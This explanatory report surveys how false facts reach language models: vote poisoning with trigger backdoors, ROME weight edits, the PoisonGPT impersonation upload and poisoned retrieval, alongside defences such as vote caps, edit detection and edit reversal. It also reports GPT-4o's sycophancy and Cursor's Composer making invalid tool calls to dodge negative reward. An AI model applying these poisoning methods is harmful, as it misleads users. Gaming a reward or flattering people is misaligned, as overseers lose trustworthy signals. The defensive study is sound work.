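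Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed in documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every size with 250 such documents, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

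They then further trained finished models, which is closer to what happens with votes. They taught a Llama model with eight billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They found the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public interface.

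These experiments don't show how many votes it takes to plant a fact. The attackers wrote the training examples themselves, and learning a response to a meaningless trigger phrase conflicts with little that a model has already learned. A claim that contradicts its earlier training probably needs many more examples, as the 16% result suggests. But an operator should be suspicious of any argument based on the premise that only 0.1% of votes could be malicious.

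Adding clean data can make an attack stronger. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers, written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt mentioned the name Michael. Afterward, the model never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists from the normal model, whose prompts mentioned other names or no name, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael. They think the clean examples help the model separate the name from the task of writing lists, so it links answering in German to the name.

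That experiment did not involve votes, and the effect appeared only with a trigger, so the result may not apply to an attack meant to change everyone's answers. But it exposes a weakness in testing suspicious votes separately, which is otherwise a sensible precaution. An operator might train a test model only on the votes from a suspicious account, see no change and conclude that they are harmless. The same votes could have a different effect once the operator mixes them with everyone else's.

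### Votes in live services

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is probably the best-documented case of votes changing a commercial model, and it involved no attacker. OpenAI believes that a new reward based on votes, together with other changes, weakened the model's primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the model became more agreeable. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

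OpenAI described this as an early assessment, and the update also included changes to memory and newer data, so votes may have caused only part of the problem. Before launch, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who got the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch.

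An A/B test that measures votes is a poor check on a model trained on votes, because the same bias affects both. Such a test would probably be even worse at finding a planted falsehood. Flattery affected many conversations and was clear within days, but a false claim about one novelist would appear only when somebody asked about her, and most people who asked wouldn't know the right answer.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict which responses from its Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of messages got one. Meta combined this reward with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them than the baseline. Too much weight on hearts also produced odd results, such as repeated closing lines like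 "Bye! Sending Love!"

Because people rarely react to messages, an attacker needs fewer votes to influence training. If a service sends a million messages and people react to 0.1% of them, it collects 1,000 reactions, and adding 200 dishonest ones would make them a sixth of the total. Meta's dataset was much larger, with about 100,000 hearts among a million examples. To judge its exposure, an operator should count the votes it trains on rather than the conversations on its service.

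Han and colleagues knew that some feedback was adversarial. They tried to filter out feedback that punished the model for justified refusals, but this helped only marginally, so they kept the adversarial examples and relied on the safety reward to counteract them. Relying on it is reasonable for dangerous instructions, but a safety reward trained to recognise harmful content can't be expected to penalise a wrong birth date.

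Some companies also learn from what users do, without asking them to vote. Cursor makes a code editor with an AI feature called Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains Tab on accepted and rejected suggestions. In its simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

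Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release an improved version as often as every five hours, after testing it for serious regressions. In live tests, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

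This speed leaves little time for anyone to investigate suspicious behaviour before it affects the model. The insecure-code result is especially relevant because an attacker could set up a worthless project and accept every unsafe suggestion. But each round uses billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from user interactions, and the signal is so noisy that training needs large batches. The experiments on poisoned votes used small, fixed datasets, so they don't show whether a few hundred dishonest acceptances would affect a system like this. Neither of Cursor's accounts describes an attack or a test of one.

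Cursor caught Composer exploiting flaws in its reward calculation. The company originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this spared it a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Any operator that discards some of its feedback for safety could create a similar loophole.

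### Limiting how much each person contributes

The simplest defence is to cap how many votes the operator uses from each account in one round of training. With a cap of five, an attacker needs 40 accounts to contribute 200 poisoned examples and 1,000 accounts to contribute 5,000. Users can still vote as often as they like, but the operator doesn't train on the extra votes.

There is little direct evidence on caps for training data. The closest research concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and their votes determine a public ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) suggests basing the cap on the behaviour of ordinary users, for example their median number of queries, and looking for accounts with unusual voting patterns. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025),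 filtering out unusual votes reduced the effect of cheating, but attackers could still move a model up by more than six places. A ranking is easier to repair than a model's weights, since the operator can delete the votes and recalculate it.

A cap requires the operator to know which votes came from the same account. A company that removes user IDs for privacy, as Anthropic does, can still apply the cap before removing them.

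Random sampling could strengthen a cap. The finding that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data concerns examples that reach the training run. If an operator has a million votes and trains on 10,000 of them chosen at random, an attacker who cast 200 votes will on average have two in the training set. To get 200 in on average, the attacker would need to cast over 20,000. Sampling also discards honest feedback, so it works best for a service with more votes than it needs. None of these studies tested it as a defence.

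### Discarding votes on dictated answers

The coin-flip prompt contains the exact sentence that the attacker wants the model to say. An operator could compare each response with the conversation before it and exclude from training any votes on responses whose wording came mostly from the user. A simple text comparison would catch the wag examples that Hillel and colleagues published, but they did not test this defence.

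Comparing the wording of prompts and responses would work less well against a careful attacker, who could state the false claim in another language, spread it over several messages or describe it indirectly. The operator would need to compare meanings as well as words, and check the whole conversation rather than the last prompt. Insecure code is even harder to catch, because the attacker asks for only one unsafe setting and the model writes the rest of the program, so the response shares little wording with the prompt. This attack also worked best in open answers.

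The filter would also discard some honest votes. People often ask a chatbot to proofread a letter or shorten a paragraph, and a good response will repeat most of what they wrote. The operator could keep these votes for training on editing tasks if it can reliably tell editing requests from requests to repeat a claim.

Ignoring votes on responses that copy the user's wording could repeat Cursor's mistake. A model in continuous training might learn to copy more often when it would otherwise get a thumbs-down, so the operator should check whether the share of discarded responses rises over time.

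In a stricter version, the operator would ask the model the question again without the user's instructions. If the model never describes the wag as a real animal without them, the operator has good reason not to reinforce that answer. But this check would also block the upvote of an honest user who told the model the correct birth date and then upvoted the corrected answer. That user's correction should go through a channel where somebody can check the evidence.

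### Comparing votes from different people

An operator can also compare a vote with other people's votes on the same answer. But few chatbot answers get votes from several people, and nobody except the attacker is likely to write a prompt about coins and wags. KTO's tendency to follow the majority doesn't help if there are no honest votes to oppose the attacker's.

One way around this is to train a model on other people's votes and use it to predict the vote in question. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* on a simpler task, labelling messages as safe or unsafe. They divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part and compared its predictions with the labels in the part left out. They removed everything from users who disagreed with the model too often, and only the labels that didn't match from the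 remaining users.

In the main test, half of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A classifier trained the ordinary way had an error rate of 31%. Removing individual suspicious labels reduced this to 19%, and also considering each user's whole record reduced it to 12%. A method given the true list of which examples came from trolls reached 8%. With no trolls, the defence raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%.

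The method that had worked best in the main test failed against trolls who submitted only hard-to-recognise unsafe messages and labelled them all safe. The error rate was 28% with the method and 21% without any defence. Someone poisoning a chatbot would probably behave more like these trolls, because every prompt would serve the attack. The experiments were also small, with about 200 training messages at a time. Ju and colleagues got similar results on real conversations with Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, but spotting a rude or nonsensical message is easier than recognising a plausible false fact.

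Another defence aims to limit the effect of false votes without identifying the dishonest voters. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who swaps the preferred and rejected responses in up to K pairs. In the simplified models they analyse, the effect of a swap on training depends only on the parameter β and on how different the two responses are. The operator can therefore calculate before training which swaps would do the most damage, without knowing which pairs the attacker changed. One version of the method removes the K pairs with the largest possible effect, and another gives such pairs less weight.

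They proved limits on how far the attack can then move the model and tested the methods on three public preference datasets. Removing pairs helped most when the attacker had concentrated on pairs with a large effect. But removal also discards honest information, and the operator has to guess K in advance. The proofs cover only simple models, and the tests on more complex ones were small and preliminary.

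The method is also poorly suited to vote buttons. It assumes that the attacker changes labels on existing pairs, but a vote attacker creates new examples and can choose the wording of both sentences in a coin-flip prompt. The attacker might keep a pair in the training set by making its two sentences so similar that the calculated effect stays low. Yang and colleagues did not test this attack, so this is an inference.

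For factual claims, an operator could require support from several unconnected users in separate conversations before a vote influences training. This would stop an attacker who has a single account but not one who has many. Corrections about little-known people would also rarely get enough support, as with Community Notes.

### Using votes only to find errors

The most reliable defence is to keep votes out of training and treat them as a sign that something may be wrong. If several people vote down answers about the novelist, the operator can send those conversations to a reviewer, who looks up her birth date. If the answers are wrong, the reviewer can have the error fixed by correcting a document the model retrieves or by editing the weights directly. Votes kept out of training can't change the weights on their own, so this defence doesn't depend on spotting the attacker.

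An operator that doesn't train on votes gives up a way to teach the model useful things about tone and format. It might try to train on votes about style and exclude votes about facts, but a response usually has both a style and factual content. The wag experiment also suggests that training on votes can change what a model states as true even when the operator only wants to improve its style.

Attackers could still waste reviewers' time by voting down true answers. They might also hope that hundreds of complaints about a report of a fraud conviction will convince a reviewer that something is wrong with it. The reviewer should therefore see the disputed answer without the number of downvotes. The operator can use that number, along with how serious an error would be, to decide which subjects to look at, since a single downvote on a medical dose may deserve attention sooner than fifty on a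 film review.

Votes can also influence a model indirectly, when an operator uses them to decide which version to release. At Meta, the reward model's scores for ten versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that users later gave them. Han and colleagues suggest using the scores, together with other checks, to block versions that users would like less. An attacker has far less power here than in training, because votes can only favour one existing version over another. But votes may well favour a version that flatters its users over one that gives the right birth date.

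## Editing a fact inside the model

In knowledge editing, the operator supplies the new answer, whereas an attacker using a vote button must first get the model to output it. Editing is therefore a more direct way to correct the novelist's birth date or to plant a false one.

### A fact in three parts

Most editing methods divide a fact into a subject, a relation and an object. For the novelist, the subject is her name, the relation is "was born in the year" and the object is 1971. An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object with 1968.

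This format suits dates, capitals and job titles, but not every correction. ChatGPT's story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen was false because the murders never happened, so there is no true object to replace the false one. The operator would have to choose a replacement, such as "has no criminal record", and hope the edit also stopped the model from repeating the story in other words.

The format also does not include evidence. The method works the same way whether the new object is true or false, so the operator depends on whatever checks a reviewer made beforehand.

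### Finding the layer

The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first had to work out which part of a model to change.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token.

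Meng and colleagues looked for the steps that matter for a fact by running the model three times on the same sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". In the first run they saved all the intermediate results. In the second they added random noise to the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. In the third they kept the noise but restored a single saved result, to measure how much it helped the model recover the answer.

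They repeated this with 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one result in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward steps mattered much more at that position than attention steps. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward steps in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name. They also conjectured that any one of these layers could store a given fact, so changing one layer would be enough.

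### Making the rank-one change

The feed-forward step ends by multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix, W. ROME treats this matrix as a store of keys and values. The input list is the key, k, which identifies the subject, and the output list is the value, v = Wk, which encodes the model's information about that subject.

ROME computes the novelist's key, k\*, by running the model on her name after each of 50 short random texts and averaging the results. It then searches for a new value, v\*, that would make the model answer 1968 if the layer produced it. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "[her name] is a", so that the model still describes her as a novelist.

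Up to this point, no weight has changed. ROME now replaces W with a new matrix, Ŵ:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The difference v\* − Wk\* is the new value minus the old one. The matrix C = KKᵀ, where K holds all the stored keys, describes the keys that the layer normally receives. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and a column multiplied by a row gives a matrix of rank one, which is where the method gets its name. Of all the matrices that return v\* for k\*, this formula gives the one that changes the other stored values least, measured by squared error.

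In a tiny example, each key and value has only two numbers. The first number in a value is the support for 1971, and the second is the support for 1968. The novelist's key is (1, 0). Another writer, who really was born in 1971, has the key (0, 1). The rows of W are (1, 1) and (0, 0), so W returns (1, 0), meaning 1971, for both writers.

With only these two keys, C is the identity matrix and drops out of the formula. The novelist's new value should be (0, 1), so the gap is (−1, 1). Multiplying this column by her key as a row gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding that matrix to W gives Ŵ, which has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The model now returns (0, 1), or 1968, for the novelist and still returns (1, 0), or 1971, for the other writer.

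A third writer, also born in 1971, has the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the novelist's. Before the edit, W returned (1.4, 0) for him. Afterwards Ŵ returns (0.8, 0.6), so 1971 still has more support, but his output has moved 60% as far towards 1968 as the novelist's did. Including his key in C would have reduced this shift to about 37% of the novelist's, but it would also have moved the second writer's output 29% as far in the opposite direction. Keys in real models are far longer, which leaves more room to keep subjects apart, but some overlap remains.

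In tests on a standard set of facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to 99.8% of direct questions and 88.1% of rephrased ones after a ROME edit, according to Youssef and colleagues' position paper on the risks of editing.

### Fine-tuning one layer, or adding text to the input

A simpler method is to train one layer on the new statement until the model gives the new answer. This training lacks the term in ROME's formula that protects other facts. When Meng and colleagues tried it on GPT-J, which has six billion weights, the model got nearly 90% of questions about neighbouring subjects wrong. On GPT-2 XL, they also tested a version that limits how far each weight can move. With the limit, the model gave the new answer to 92.3% of direct questions, compared with 99.6% without it.

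An operator can also add text to the model's input instead of changing its weights. The text might be a sentence giving the novelist's birth year as 1968, sometimes with a few examples of questions answered from such sentences. This edit works only while the text is in the input, so the operator has to add it whenever someone asks about her. It is also the easiest kind of edit to undo, because deleting the text restores the old answer.

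### Who could plant a fact this way

Someone who gets a false request through an operator's editing queue needs no technical skill, because the operator's staff or software makes the edit. The requester can't choose the method or retry a failed edit, but a successful edit reaches everyone who uses the model.

However, no large operator is publicly known to correct its public models by editing single facts. OpenAI, for instance, told Max Schrems that it could not correct his birth date. An attack through an editing queue is therefore a risk for operators considering such a queue, and no case has been documented. In the experiments described below, the researchers edited the weights or the input themselves, without a reviewer, so their results show what happens after a false correction is accepted, not how often reviewers accept one.

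An insider with access to the weights can skip the queue. ROME changes a single matrix, at most 1% of the model's weights, and needs only one example of the new fact. Youssef and colleagues point out that controlling the training data doesn't protect a company from an employee who can alter the finished model.

A third possibility is to alter an open model and publish it. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes a 2023 demonstration by their company, Mithril Security. They took GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had released, and used ROME to make it name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, under the account name "EleuterAI", without the h. A school that downloaded this copy for a history chatbot would have passed the error on to its pupils.

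The altered model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a safety benchmark, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. ToxiGen concerns toxic language, not history, which makes the small difference less surprising. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not disclose that the model was rigged to spread disinformation. Hugging Face disabled the account's repository after the company admitted what it had done. The demonstration showed that someone could publish such a model, but not that many people would use it.

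Anyone who checks the account name can avoid this trick, because only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under its real name. A model openly presented as an improved version is harder to check. Huynh and Hardouin explain that even if a publisher releases its data and code, small random differences in hardware and software make it practically impossible to reproduce the weights. They proposed cryptographic certificates that tie a model to its training data and code. Their company was about to launch a product that did this, so they had a commercial interest in the problem.

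Youssef and colleagues also want independent verification of what publishers say about how they trained their models. They suggest building models that lose their general abilities if someone edits them without a private key, though they concede that this may be hard. Neither measure would stop an operator's own staff from using the key to apply a false correction that a reviewer had accepted.

### How often planted facts take hold

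Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) published the first systematic study of these attacks, *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* They collected false statements about common knowledge, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips, and false specialist claims from chemistry, biology, geology, medicine and physics.

They tested three methods on five models with seven or eight billion weights: ROME, fine-tuning one layer, and adding text to the input. After each edit, they asked a direct question, such as "What do vaccines contain?", a rephrased version of it, and a related question. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama3-8b.

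| Method | Common, direct | Common, rephrased | Common, related | Specialist, direct | Specialist, rephrased | Specialist, related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90% | 70% | 72% | 52% | 47% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 88% | 72% | 86% | 67% | 62% | 62% |
| Text in the input | 76% | 65% | 66% | 60% | 61% | 33% |

Before the edits, the model gave the false answer to about 10% of the rephrased common-knowledge questions and to no more than 2% of any other kind of question. The edits therefore caused nearly all of the false answers it gave afterward.

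Results varied widely between models. On direct questions about common knowledge, ROME succeeded 45% of the time with Alpaca, and fine-tuning succeeded 29% of the time with one version of Mistral. An insider or a publisher of altered models can test an edit and try another method if it fails, so they could probably do better than the average success rate.

Specialist falsehoods were harder to plant with ROME in Llama3-8b, but they may do more harm once planted because few people could spot them. Most people would reject a claim about microchips in vaccines but not a false claim about bone cells.

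The edits barely affected Llama3-8b's scores on general tests. After ROME planted a falsehood, the average score fell from 62.4% to 61.1% on one test of general knowledge and from 35.8% to 35.2% on another. Scores on mathematics and logical inference changed by less than a tenth of a point. Edits that corrected errors had about the same effect as edits that planted them. As in the wag experiment, ordinary benchmarks would not detect the change, since they are unlikely to contain a question about the edited fact.

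An edit can affect a model's other answers even when its scores stay stable. Chen and colleagues also planted single sentences expressing a stereotype. With ROME or fine-tuning, one such sentence about gender could make the model's answers more biased on unrelated questions, including questions about race and religion.

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) is a larger benchmark that combines several earlier collections. On its single-step questions, ROME raised the share of Llama3-8B's answers that matched the planted fact from 22% to 99%, but only 42% of the answers that should have stayed the same did so. General test scores again changed little, so an operator would learn more from questions about other specific facts than from another general exam.

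Their evidence on general scores is less independent than it looks, because their figures for biased edits exactly match those of Chen and colleagues. Their other results suggest that ROME's side effects are avoidable. WISE, a method that keeps new facts in a separate memory, produced the planted answer every time in Llama3-8B and left all the other tested answers unchanged. An attacker who used WISE would leave far fewer odd answers to notice.

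### When edits fail to spread

Critics object that editing changes an answer without changing what follows from it. If an edit sets the novelist's birth year to 1968, the model should also be able to calculate her age when her first book appeared. The related questions used by Chen and colleagues could be much easier, since their example only replaces "vaccines" with "immunizations".

Edited models do much worse on multi-step questions, which combine several facts. In the tests by Mao and colleagues, Llama3-8B recalled every fact ROME had planted when asked about each one separately. On multi-step questions, it reached the answer implied by the planted facts only 21% of the time, up from 16% before the edits.

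Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues found an even larger gap in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before it answers (*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, 2026). They used ROME to plant realistic changes, such as new company heads. The model gave the new answer to 90% of direct questions, 38% of rephrased ones and 3% of multi-step ones. When they let it reason first, its success rate fell to 5% even on direct questions. They made all the edits as a batch, while the original ROME inserts one fact at a time, so the number of edits may explain part of the failure.

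Making many edits can also damage a model. Youssef and colleagues cite research in which long series of ROME edits erased the earlier ones and eventually made models unusable. Some single edits also caused models to collapse, though later versions of ROME avoid most of these failures. Edits placed in the input also work less well as their number grows. With the best such method that Mao and colleagues tried on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on multi-step questions fell from 70% with one edit to 46% with all 3,000.

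These weaknesses hurt honest correctors more than attackers. An attacker may need to plant only one false fact, and may not care whether the model's other answers agree with it as long as people who ask the obvious question get the lie. An operator with a public correction channel may have thousands of facts to fix. If the model gives the novelist's correct birth year but still calculates her age from the old one, the correction has only partly worked.

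The result for reasoning models is more encouraging. If other models behave like Qwen3-32B, a simple ROME edit will often fail in an assistant that reasons before answering. But this protection depends on the editing method, and Gao and colleagues have developed a more effective one.

The method starts with a short background story that explains the new fact. The model then writes questions that require combining this fact with things it already knows. One copy of the model answers them with access to the story, and a second copy learns to give the same answers, usually without seeing the story. Training changes a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

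When it reasoned first, the trained model gave answers consistent with the new fact to 98% of direct questions and 94% of multi-step questions about realistic changes. It did about as well without reasoning. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge didn't fall. Gao and colleagues also trained the model on five successive batches of edits, and its performance on earlier batches declined only modestly.

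Facts that strongly contradicted what the model had already learned, such as Swedish being the official language of Japan, were harder to implant. When the training examples contained only final answers, the model got 89% of multi-step questions right without reasoning and 44% with it. In one case it recalled the new fact, labelled it "fictional" and went back to the old one. When the training examples also included reasoning, the model got 83% right.

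Attackers could use the same method. A plausible falsehood is probably the easiest kind to plant firmly, because it conflicts with little that the model has learned. A birth year that is off by three years looks much more like a realistic update than the example of Swedish in Japan does. The method requires a story, a set of questions and a training run, which is more work than a ROME edit, but an insider or a publisher could manage it. Someone who submits a false request wouldn't have to do any of this work, because an operator that uses the method to make its corrections reliable would also apply it to every false correction it accepts.

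### Detecting an edit

An operator that has kept the original weights can compare them with the current ones and see at once whether anyone has changed them. This comparison doesn't identify the edited fact. It also doesn't help much with a downloaded model whose publisher says it has trained the model further, because those weights are supposed to differ from the original.

A defender who lacks the original weights can train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, on the model's internal states or output probabilities. Edits often leave traces, such as unusually high confidence in the new answer. Mao and colleagues detected ROME edits in GPT-2 XL with high accuracy, but found that such classifiers need training for each editing method and don't generalise well to unfamiliar ones. The defender also has to know which facts to test. A journalist who downloads a model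 can check a list of likely targets, but the list probably won't include a novelist's birth date.

Edits in the input leave no trace in the weights. A company whose app passes users' questions to someone else's model might add false text that the users never see. To detect such edits, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, trained a classifier on the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens. With the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, it caught 86% of the edited inputs, and 80% of the inputs it flagged had been edited.

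Half of the inputs in that test were edited, far more than a defender would normally see. The same figures imply that the classifier also flagged about 21% of the unedited inputs. If one input in a hundred were edited, about 96% of the flagged inputs would be unedited.

Users could in principle cancel such an edit. The same researchers tuned special tokens that make a model ignore the text before them, and recovered the original answer in more than 80% of cases in several models. But these tokens would also make the model ignore a true correction, and tuning them requires access to the model's internals.

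### Telling harmful edits from honest ones

An operator that corrects its own model expects to find edits, so it needs to know which of them are harmful. In *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to sort facts into unedited ones, honest updates and four kinds of harmful edit: misinformation, bias, offensive content and dangerous advice. They tested four models and three editing methods, but not ROME.

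The best classifier was wrong 13.82% of the time. The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.745. The classifiers had most trouble with unedited facts, which they often labelled as edited. At the best error rate, checking 10,000 facts would produce about 1,380 wrong labels, too many for an operator to reverse edits automatically.

Even these results may overstate how well a classifier can detect harmful edits. The honest updates were factual answers from one collection, while much of the harmful material came from other collections and included insults and encouragement of suicide. A classifier can separate such groups by subject and tone without learning anything about truth. The edit that changes the novelist's birth year to 1968 and the one that changes it back to 1971 have the same form and tone, so such a classifier has little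 basis for telling them apart, and only outside evidence can show which is the attack.

The classifiers' accuracy depended little on whether the edits had worked, so an operator might find traces of an insider's failed attempt and investigate before the next one succeeds.

### Tracing and reversing an edit

Defenders would benefit from a way to identify an edit's content without having to guess which question to ask. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, using only the altered model's weights. They made 600 known edits to a model and trained one of its layers to output the new object from the edited matrix. The trained model could then usually output the correct object for edits not used in training. If it produced "Gagarin", for example, an investigator would know roughly what to look for.

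Their method for reversing edits relies on the same mathematics as ROME. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size. A ROME edit adds one such piece, which has to be large to override the old fact. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece of the edited matrix was almost identical to the edit. Youssef and colleagues therefore removed the largest pieces and kept the rest, without needing to know the content of the edit. The table shows the results of removing the fifteen largest pieces after ROME edits.

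| Model | New object named correctly | Original answer restored | Planted answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99% | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-J | 98% | 79% | 2% |
| Llama3-8B | 96% | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 63% | 25% |

The often-quoted figure of 94% applies only to GPT-2 XL, the oldest and smallest of the four models. In the newer models, the edit was spread over several pieces, which made it harder to remove cleanly. After the reversal, Qwen2.5-7B still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series. The researchers also compared only the first token of each answer, so a restored answer could differ from the original after that.

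Even so, these are strong results for a method that needs neither the original weights nor any information about the edit. Mao and colleagues had concluded that weight changes are hard to revert without the original model. In Llama3-8B, the reversal did not lower scores on six language tests. Youssef and colleagues report that the method also works on multiple edits and with several other editing methods. They did not test it on facts taught through background stories, where there may be no single oversized piece.

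Removing pieces of the matrix also gave a rough sign of whether anyone had edited it. Researchers varied the number of removed pieces from zero to fifteen and counted the different continuations the model gave to the same unrelated text. An edited Llama3-8B gave 1.84 on average, compared with 1.36 for the unedited model. Because the gap is so small, a high count is a reason to investigate, not proof of tampering.

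An operator that still has the original weights can restore them, so the method is most useful to people who downloaded an altered model and can't get a clean copy. The method removes honest edits as well as malicious ones. If an operator had corrected the novelist's birth year with ROME, reversing the edit would probably bring back 1971.

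## Adding corrections to the documents a model searches

Corrections are easier to undo if the system uses retrieval, because the operator can keep them in documents outside the model and delete any that turn out to be wrong. This makes retrieval the easiest place to correct errors, but many systems search pages that strangers can write or edit, so errors are also easy to plant there.

### How retrieval works

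Before anyone asks a question, the operator splits its documents into passages, each perhaps a paragraph long. A program called an encoder turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

When a user asks a question, the system makes an embedding of the question and compares it with those of the passages. A common measure is cosine similarity:

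sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom line divides by the size of each list, so only their direction matters. The result is 1 if the lists point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The system then ranks the passages by similarity and puts the top few, often five, into the model's input with the question. The model writes its answer from them.

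Suppose the operator adds a passage from the novelist's publisher that gives her birth year as 1968. The correction can take effect as soon as the system has embedded the passage. Staff can read the passage and see who added it. But the correction works only if the search finds the passage and the model bases its answer on it.

### Storing corrections with the questions they answer

The search can easily miss a correction. An extract from a birth register has little in common with the question "How old is she?", so other passages about the novelist may rank higher.

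Bang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose a system called PatchRAG that stores each correction with the question that originally got a wrong answer. An entry has three parts: the question qᵢ, the corrected answer aᵢ and the supporting evidence cᵢ. When a user asks a new question q, each entry gets a score:

Sᵢ(q) = λ × sim(q, qᵢ) + (1 − λ) × sim(q, cᵢ)

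The constant λ sets how much the stored question counts compared with the evidence. In the experiments it was 0.5, so they counted equally.

Suppose a user asks how old the novelist is. The entry about her birth date has a similarity of 0.9 for the stored question and 0.3 for the register extract, so it scores 0.6. An entry about her literary prizes has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5, so it scores 0.45. A search using only the evidence would have ranked the prizes entry first. PatchRAG puts the highest-scoring entries into the model's input as examples, followed by the user's question.

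Bang and colleagues tested this with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on three public sets of general-knowledge questions. They first filled the store with machine-made entries, then added expert corrections that matched the test questions in meaning but used different words. They also added faulty corrections to measure the harm they did. The first two columns show the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one, while the HotpotQA scores include partial credit.

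| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchRAG before the expert corrections | 36.2 | 76.8 | 44.8 |
| PatchRAG after them | 49.8 | 83.9 | 53.2 |
| A model retrained on the corrections (RAFT) | 41.9 | 80.5 | 49.4 |
| PatchRAG, half of the corrected answers wrong | 44.1 | 78.0 | 42.6 |
| PatchRAG, three quarters wrong | 37.2 | 74.8 | 32.5 |
| PatchRAG, a right and a wrong answer stored together | 43.9 | 78.2 | 42.4 |

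With sound corrections, PatchRAG gained 9.7 points on average, about twice as much as retraining, and without the delay. When the researchers shortened the retraining to save time, its accuracy fell sharply. But PatchRAG's gain depends on a search that compares meanings. With an older method that matches keywords, it gained only 1.3 points.

Even when the document store contained the right answer, about half of the model's responses on Natural Questions didn't match the expected answer. Some of these were probably correct but worded differently. An operator should still check that an added correction works by asking the question again in several wordings.

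Bang and colleagues describe the decline with faulty corrections as gradual. That is true of the first two sets, but on HotpotQA the system did worse when half of the corrections were wrong than it had before the experts made any. Storing both a right and a wrong answer to the same question had the same effect. Entries that left the answer blank were nearly useless, so a report of an error that doesn't include the right answer doesn't belong in such a store.

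None of these tests included an attacker. The scores are averages over many questions, but an attacker may care about only one of them and would choose which wrong answer to plant.

### What a planted text has to do

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, showed that for an attack to work, the planted text must rank among the top passages for the attacker's chosen question and lead the model to give the attacker's answer. They therefore built each false text from two parts, one that closely matches the question and one that supports the false answer.

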